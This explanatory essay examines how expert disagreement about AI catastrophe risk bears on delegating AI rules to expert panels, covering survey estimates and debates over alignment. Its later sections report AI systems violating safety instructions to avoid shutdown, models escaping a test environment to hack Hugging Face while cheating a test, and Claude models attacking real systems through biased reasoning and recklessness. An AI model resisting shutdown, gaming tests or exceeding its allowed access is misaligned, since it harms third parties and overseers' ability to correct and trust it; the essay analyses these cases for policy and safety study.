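# Expert Disagreement About AI Risk and the Case for Delegating AI Rules to Experts

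## What is technocratic delegation, and why would expert disagreement be a problem for it?

Technocratic delegation means giving unelected experts power to set rules, or to supply the findings that rules are based on, because of what they know. In most rich democracies, for example, a committee of specialists at the central bank sets the interest rate without a vote in parliament. Governments have given similar powers to regulators of energy and telecommunications. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define delegation as a formal legal decision that moves policy-making authority from elected bodies to institutions that voters do not elect and politicians do not directly manage.

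Governments have begun to set up expert bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) too. These are panels, boards or agencies whose members are chosen for their expertise rather than elected. They are appealing because AI is hard to understand and changes faster than legislatures do. But experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Some think advanced AI could well bring a catastrophe, a very large harm that in the worst case means human extinction. Others put the chance close to nil, and the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. This disagreement is a problem for a legislature that delegates a question on the grounds that experts know the answer.

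### Advice, findings and binding rules

How serious the problem is depends on how much power the experts hold. Those with the least power only advise. They publish an assessment, and governments decide what to do with it. Most international AI bodies work this way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose forty experts the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026, must give governments one summary report a year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes that report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and UN News (2026) calls the panel's role scientific rather than regulatory. The other large international assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry,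 Science and Resources notes on a web page of the same title. Under Thatcher and Stone Sweet's strict definition, neither body has received a delegation, because governments have transferred no authority to either.

Fact-finding carries more weight, because the law obliges the decision-maker to use what the experts establish. The closest equivalent in AI is the Scientific Panel under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes how it works. Sixty independent experts can, by simple majority, send the European Commission a "qualified alert" that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at Union level, or that it meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk". The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also designate the model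 as one with systemic risk, which brings duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But under the text of the provision, the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert, so the panel's findings allow it to act but don't require it to.

Central banks and independent regulators make binding rules. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) write in *Reversing delegation?* that elected politicians can override these institutions only under strict conditions, if at all, and stress that the institutions' decisions are never merely technical. An interest rate helps savers or borrowers, and a regulator's price ceiling falls on particular firms. Thatcher and Stone Sweet measure an institution's real freedom, its "zone of discretion", as the powers it has received minus the instruments politicians keep for constraining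 or reversing it. An agency that writes binding rules may therefore have less freedom than its statute suggests if the legislature can easily veto them.

Advice can do harm even when nobody has to take it. The UN Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in 2027, must then hold talks among governments to reach common understandings on priorities. A risk that the panel plays down will be less likely to become a priority in those talks. The panel also exercised full discretion over the content of its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). On climate change, by contrast, governments help define the questions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change examines and they approve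 its summaries, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Experts can influence the policy agenda without holding official positions. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement in which prominent researchers warned of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed initiatives towards global governance of AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of technological prediction, recounts the episode and observes that policy leaders have often deferred to the AI expert community. The timing suggests that the experts' advice mattered, though it does not prove that the statement caused the proposals.

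### The two camps and their numbers

Much of the disagreement is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment differs from control, because people might keep even a misaligned system in check with good enough safeguards.

Most experts fall into one of two camps according to their broad view of AI risk. The concerned camp holds that alignment may fail in very capable systems, and that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to shape policy now. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is in this camp and signed the 2023 statement. The sceptical camp regards catastrophe as very unlikely, or the case for expecting it as too speculative to build rules on. Its well-known members include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal" technology that societies will absorb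 gradually. These labels are coarse, and people within each camp differ a lot. Members of the two camps also work together, and Hinton, Narayanan and Kapoor all contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues. An advisory report can accommodate them all by describing their dispute and leaving it open, which a regulator that has to approve or block a model cannot do.

When these experts say that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, they are giving a subjective probability, which measures how strongly they believe it will happen. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of a catastrophe as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can work out the chance of an accident by counting past accidents, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. Two people can look at the same facts, make no arithmetic errors and still give different numbers.

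Surveys reduce many such estimates to one number, and the result depends on the method. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer in order of size, is 2%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 14.6%, because the one very high answer raises it. The same five answers can therefore be reported as a risk of one in fifty or about one in seven. The wording of the question also affects the result. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites survey work in which the median year for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on how the question was framed.

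### Facts, methods and values

Disagreements over facts concern what is or will be the case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points to a disagreement over whether any safety measures can be enough to contain a highly capable system that is not aligned. The answer does not depend on what anyone prefers, and better research could in principle settle it.

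Experts sometimes agree on what happened but disagree about what it is evidence for. The United Nations report records that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. One researcher may treat this as an early sign of how deployed systems will behave, while another may reply that a contrived test reveals little about ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret, because leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. These are disagreements about methods, and the UN Panel acknowledges that methods for evaluating AI are "underdeveloped".

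Experts' values affect how they rank harms. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) polled a panel of experts on the future of European AI governance. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% named concentration of power, 46% disinformation and 41% algorithmic discrimination, and several volunteered that near- and mid-term harms to society worried them more than long-term existential risk. Part of that ranking may reflect factual beliefs, since anyone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible will rank it low. A rough way to separate values from factual beliefs is to imagine that the panel agreed on every probability. Any remaining dispute, such as one over how much present injustice to tolerate for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, would be about values.

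In practice, disagreements about facts and about values overlap. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, gives the example of statistical significance. A scientist who picks a cut-off has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed effect, and data alone can't settle how to weigh them. AI policy has a similar problem, which the UN Panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act on it. How much proof they should demand before restricting a model depends on which mistake they fear more, even though it looks like a question of method. This matters for delegation because experts have a good claim to settle facts but, as Reiss argues, no better access to values than anyone else.

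### The argument from disagreement

Put as a series of steps, the case against delegating rules on AI catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Delegation is justified because experts apply knowledge that legislators lack.
2. That requires knowledge settled enough for any competent appointee to reach much the same result.
3. On AI catastrophe there is no such knowledge.
4. So whoever picks the experts picks the result.

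The opening premise is weaker than it looks. Thatcher and Stone Sweet count expertise as only one of four common reasons to delegate. Politicians also want to make their promises credible, get rules written efficiently and avoid blame for unpopular ones. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. He argues that expertise cannot justify an independent agency, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. In his view, independence is justified because officials who do not face voters can stick to a goal that the public supports when politicians would be tempted to drop it. If Tucker is right, step 1 fails for binding rules but holds for advice and fact-finding, where experts have only their knowledge to offer. The main test of step 1 is a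 separate question raised by philosophers, most forcefully David Estlund, about whether expertise gives anyone the right to decide for others.

Step 2 has support even among people who favor delegation. Tucker's criteria, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, allow delegation only where the policy instruments "are confidently expected to work" and the agency will not have to make big choices about society's values. Reiss draws a similar line, treating flying a plane as a technical problem because the pilot and passengers want the same thing and everyone knows how to achieve it, so it hardly matters which qualified pilot is flying.

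Still, this step may require too much agreement. Tucker's condition is about instruments, and two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 20% might both favour making companies report serious incidents. One body can also face some questions that experts agree on and others that they dispute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to be high-impact if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and sixty competent people who see the records should agree on whether it did. The same people could disagree about whether the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk". The best available evidence on how much agreement delegation needs comes from how other fields delegated decisions while their own experts disagreed.

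The evidence on step 3 is the size of the spread in expert opinion, what lies behind the dispute over alignment, and whether debate narrows it. Even when the spread is wide, one camp may be right, and for good reasons, but this is of little use to a legislator who cannot tell which camp it is. Reiss, writing about economics, thinks outsiders cannot tell, because no standard for judging an economist's expertise is independent of theoretical and political convictions. The philosopher Adam Gibbons calls this line of thought the "Argument from Political Disagreement" and rejects it, so whether an outsider can tell who is right remains open.

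The five imaginary experts illustrate the conclusion in step 4. If the one who said 60% is replaced by one who says 1%, the mean falls from 14.6% to 2.8%, though the median only moves from 2% to 1%. On the EU's Scientific Panel, if all sixty members vote, any 31 who agree can issue or prevent an alert. The European poll may show the same effect. Its experts ranked regulation last among the key issues as a threat to innovation, and *Governing rapid technological change* acknowledges that the make-up of the poll's panel may explain this.

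But whether "whoever picks the experts picks the result" follows from disagreement also depends on how the institution is designed. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, insists that "personnel is NOT policy" in a well-designed independent agency, because the legislature sets a specific objective after public debate, which leaves appointees little room to substitute their own. That works for a central bank with an inflation target, because anyone can check the published figures to see whether the bank has met it. Published figures can't show in the same way whether an agency has met a target for the probability of an event that has never happened. So step 4 depends on whether choosing the experts still decides the rules when mandates and voting procedures constrain them, and on whether the people who make the appointments in fact favour one camp.

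## How far apart are expert estimates of AI catastrophe?

Step 3 of the argument from disagreement is the claim that there is no settled knowledge about AI catastrophe. People who make this argument usually cite prominent experts' estimates of the chance of "doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Hinton says 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10–25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

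These people are estimating different outcomes. Scribner notes that some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", while a researcher at his company gives more than 10% for AI killing all humans, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Surveys are easier to interpret because everyone answers a stated question, but the question differs between surveys.

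### Survey results

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute polls them every month, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an accurate record on short-term questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In this wave, a catastrophe meant AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years.

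The panel made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. So two experts who agree on how dangerous a given system would be can still differ fivefold on the risk this century because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

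Combining these forecasts into a single figure requires knowing how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, gives average weights of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves about half for the scenario in between. If the risk in that middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4–8%. This estimate is rough because the weights come from an earlier wave, and because the Institute had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later classify AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. The Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

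Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reported much higher estimates for a much shorter period. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the figure for false information was 12.8%. But the study's threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the panel's. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a large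 enough wave of AI-assisted fraud would qualify even if nobody died.

People who work on existential risk give the highest estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

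Two older surveys still shape the debate. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question, which set no date, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).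 AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still lists those results as "coming soon".

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI directly kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage | 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
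| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% (experts) or 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

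### The effect of the question

Much of the spread in the table may come from differences in the questions, since the same experts give very different estimates for different levels of harm. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% or 5%, depending on the speed of AI progress.

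Experts give similar estimates when they use similar thresholds for harm. Both the panel and the Delphi study used a threshold of $100 billion. The panel gave a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031, or about 16% if that figure is conditional on such an event happening by 2050. The Delphi experts gave between 13% and 21.5% for the five risks they considered most severe. The comparison is loose, since the panel also counted any event with 50 deaths and the Delphi experts rated each risk separately. Still, it suggests that the Delphi study looks more alarming than the panel mainly because of what it counted as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that their definition was more lenient than those in forecasting tournaments, which produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

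Even among the worst outcomes, estimates depend on how catastrophe is defined. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at about 2.1%, over five times their figure for extinction. One respondent at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of its 5% median is about literal extinction, and some of its respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Describing this figure in headlines as the risk of extinction probably overstates what the researchers believe.

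The choice of average also affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the panel's figures are medians. In the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median for the same answers.

Small changes in wording can make answers inconsistent. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for two versions, including one limited to the next hundred years. It was 10% for the third, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Grace and colleagues report that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

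The format of the answer may have a much larger effect. The 2022 tournament's organizers showed one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it might not hold among people with more mathematical training. It also doubts that someone who means 0.0001% would write 5% when they could write 0% or 1%. This is a good defence of the median but a weaker defence of the very low answers, because whether someone writes 1% or one in a million may depend on how they are used to writing numbers.

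### Who counts as an expert

There is no licence or degree in AI risk, so each survey team set its own definition of an expert. Grace and colleagues counted anyone who had published in one of six leading AI venues. These people know how AI works, but few of them specialise in its dangers. Only 10.3% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Central to the concerned camp's case is "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, but in another survey only 21% of AI experts had heard of it.

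Saeri and colleagues instead required two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab or policy think tank, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. People who pass this test know the arguments better. But many of them chose the field because they already thought the risks were serious, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be more worried than experts in general. This problem is worse at the 2026 summit. One critic of its survey estimated that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. A legislature looking for experts faces the same trade-off between people who know AI but haven't studied its risks and people who studied the risks because they were worried.

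Estimates of AI catastrophe vary with the group surveyed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups estimated the chance that human-level AI would turn out to be an existential catastrophe. Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, and those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 18%. The two more technical groups, members of a Greek AI association and the field's most-cited authors, gave 6% and 8%. In the 2022 tournament, experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times that of superforecasters. The summit's median was five times that of the 2023 survey on a similar question, though AI had advanced a lot in between.

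Critics suspect that the 2023 result also depended on who took part and what they were asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The article also discusses the worry that effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat, draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts has good evidence against the charge that worried researchers were especially likely to take part. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

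A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought that AI has more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. The survey also included an open-ended question about what worried researchers most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the replies that existential risk is not a main concern. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. But the two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, that its benefits are likely to outweigh its risks, and that disinformation is the most pressing problem today.

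### Disagreement between individuals

People from the same group who answer the same question still differ widely. The 59 summit answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. In one analysis of the 2022 tournament's data, which left out seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for extinction was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons. They disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks like cybercrime, which have past cases to learn from.

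Individual experts also disagree about AI questions other than catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the first three waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which covered such questions. Disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and the rest was the uncertainty that each expert expressed about their own forecast.

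The often-quoted factor of a hundred or more is the gap between the concerned and sceptical camps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that when a 2023 project brought the two camps together under a shared definition, the concerned group's final estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a factor of about 170. But the organisers had recruited these people because they disagreed. The typical answers of broader groups to the same question usually differ by a factor of four to eight. A legislature that recruits from one camp will therefore shift the estimate much more than one that prefers, say, engineers to philosophers.

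### Where the experts agree

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. So superforecasters are not less worried than experts about every AI risk, and in the 2022 tournament they gave AI priority for extra resources despite their low estimates of extinction.

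Experts also agree on some matters of policy. Those in the Delphi study judged that practical, cost-effective safeguards would make all 24 risks less severe. They held the developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, and for most risks at least 90% of their ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They rated the responsibility of governments and regulators similarly high. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results narrow the claim in step 3.

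### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI should not guide policy. They wrote that a probability can come from counting similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from personal judgement. In their view, AI catastrophe has no similar past events to count, and nobody has a theory of AI as well tested as the physics that astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, and they think a government needs a better reason than that to restrict what people may do.

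Forecasters can earn trust through a good track record, but it is hard to build one on very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives every unlikely disaster a 1% chance and another gives 0.01%. The Brier score, a common accuracy measure, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. Each time no disaster comes, the first forecaster loses 0.0001 points and the second practically nothing, so it would take a great many forecasts to tell who is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting AI with human-level general abilities. The accuracy scores available so far for the 2022 tournament cover only its short-term questions. Hinton, who gives a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

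Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, gives two replies. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Second, policy always relies on guesses about the future. A government that decides not to regulate is also betting on how large the harms will be, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable, and says they should usually lead to more careful analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

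Grace's replies show that the surveys are useful evidence of what researchers believe, but the figures still aren't accurate enough for every decision. A rule that cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of 2,500 if that chance is 0.4%, and in one out of 40 if it is 25%. A cheap rule, such as incident reporting, may be worthwhile either way. A long halt to the training of advanced models would be very expensive, and might be worthwhile only at the higher figure. For a decision like that, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the surveys can't supply the number needed. But a legislature that ignored the risk for this reason would in effect be treating the chance as zero, and there is no better evidence for zero than for 25%.

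## What do experts dispute about how hard AI is to align?

An expert body on AI could manage without an agreed probability of catastrophe if it knew how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to check whether a developer had succeeded. Bridge inspectors don't need to forecast how many bridges will collapse this century, because they know what loads steel can bear and can apply that knowledge to each bridge. Experts disagree about how much of the equivalent knowledge exists for AI, and some doubt that it is the knowledge that matters most.

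### Yudkowsky and Soares: a field like alchemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the bleakest of the main positions. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will pursue in situations training did not cover. They therefore expect a system far more capable than people to pursue goals its makers never intended. Such a system could stop people from correcting it, so its makers would have to get its goals right the first time.

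In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the disagreement among experts as a sign that the field is at an early stage, like alchemy before chemistry. Of the three researchers who shared computing's highest award for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence and LeCun dismisses the danger. Experts in a mature field don't differ this much about how a machine works. AI companies can build more capable systems without understanding them, so the field's immaturity isn't reassuring, as it often is elsewhere. Physicists who are still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, can't build a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation in AI to physicists arguing about the basics of their field while setting off larger and larger explosions.

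Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute the disagreement to differences in worldview and standards of evidence that further research is unlikely to reconcile. The disagreement alone fits either explanation, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it doesn't prove their thesis. If nobody understands these systems, that is a reason for caution, but also for doubting anyone who is sure the systems will fail. The claim that failure is the default therefore depends on the argument about training.

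### Frontier labs: test, correct and repeat

Many researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, expect to improve alignment step by step. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem. He also thinks waiting for AI systems that can do science to find a solution would be a mistake, because companies will already be deploying powerful agents widely by then. He recommends "defence in depth", which combines several imperfect safeguards so that each covers gaps in the others.

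A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a similar plan. Researchers would examine a model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour and watch the model closely after release, correcting any problems they found. The post argues that this could almost entirely remove the risk of unknowingly putting misaligned agents in a position to cause severe harm, even without further breakthroughs.

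On this view, serious failures will show up first in milder forms, and each new model will show less of the misbehaviour that developers found in the last. However, the Anthropic post expresses confidence only about agents at about the level of human experts. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about systems well beyond that level, so both positions could be right about the next few models. They disagree about whether methods that work on a system people can still correct will also work on one that can resist correction.

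Some lab researchers are not confident that they have enough time. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a round-up on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Soares thought the letter did too little and came too late.

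### Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary engineering and security

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misalignment should lie outside the model. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

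Their main argument is about how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can look for deception with tools that improve as AI does. Operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and strengthen the computer networks it might attack. The two researchers expect market forces to encourage much of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps.

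This view was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that such incidents are primarily a security problem. They argue that OpenAI had not controlled its agents adequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They think extra money would do more good in research on control than in research on alignment. They also think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible early, while agents are still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they have done.

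But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This is a real problem for their argument about the robot, which relies on tests to catch bad behaviour before it does any damage, because at OpenAI the damage happened during the tests.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI safety community largely saw the incident as a crisis for alignment and expects the problem to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the incident should convince anyone that misalignment will be a key concern (*OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*). Kate Klonick draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), arguing that the AI did not "go rogue" and that self-serving hype steers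 regulators towards the wrong fixes.

People who worry about misalignment also disagreed about how to interpret the incident. The Astral Codex Ten round-up quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who warned against treating it as proof that alignment training fails. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training. Another commentator blamed the test, which gave credit only for the solution its designers intended but didn't tell the models what that solution was. If training exercises have the same flaw, they could teach models that cheating is rewarded. That would be an alignment failure, but developers could reduce it by writing better exercises.

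### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic's incidents make a better test case, because the company published two different interpretations of them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and later found a fourth in records the first search had missed. In each test, Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

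Anthropic published the first interpretation of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that real systems were part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

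In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also identified two forms of misalignment. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

Experiments on Mythos 5 supported the new reading. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the computer outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described its observations as signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its attack, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of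 runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When the researchers told it outright that the target was on the public internet, it always abandoned that line of attack.

They also reran the model that had stopped attacking, a result that had been encouraging in July. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

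Other results were more hopeful. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test.

### How each position fits the evidence

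The test-and-correct view predicts this improvement between models. Anthropic found a fault, measured it and trained models that showed less of it. But the view also depends on developers finding faults in time, and Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The oldest incident dated from January 2026 and was discovered only after the company gathered more records for outside investigators in August. Anthropic calls alignment "unsettled science" and supports slowing the development of frontier AI to give safety research more time.

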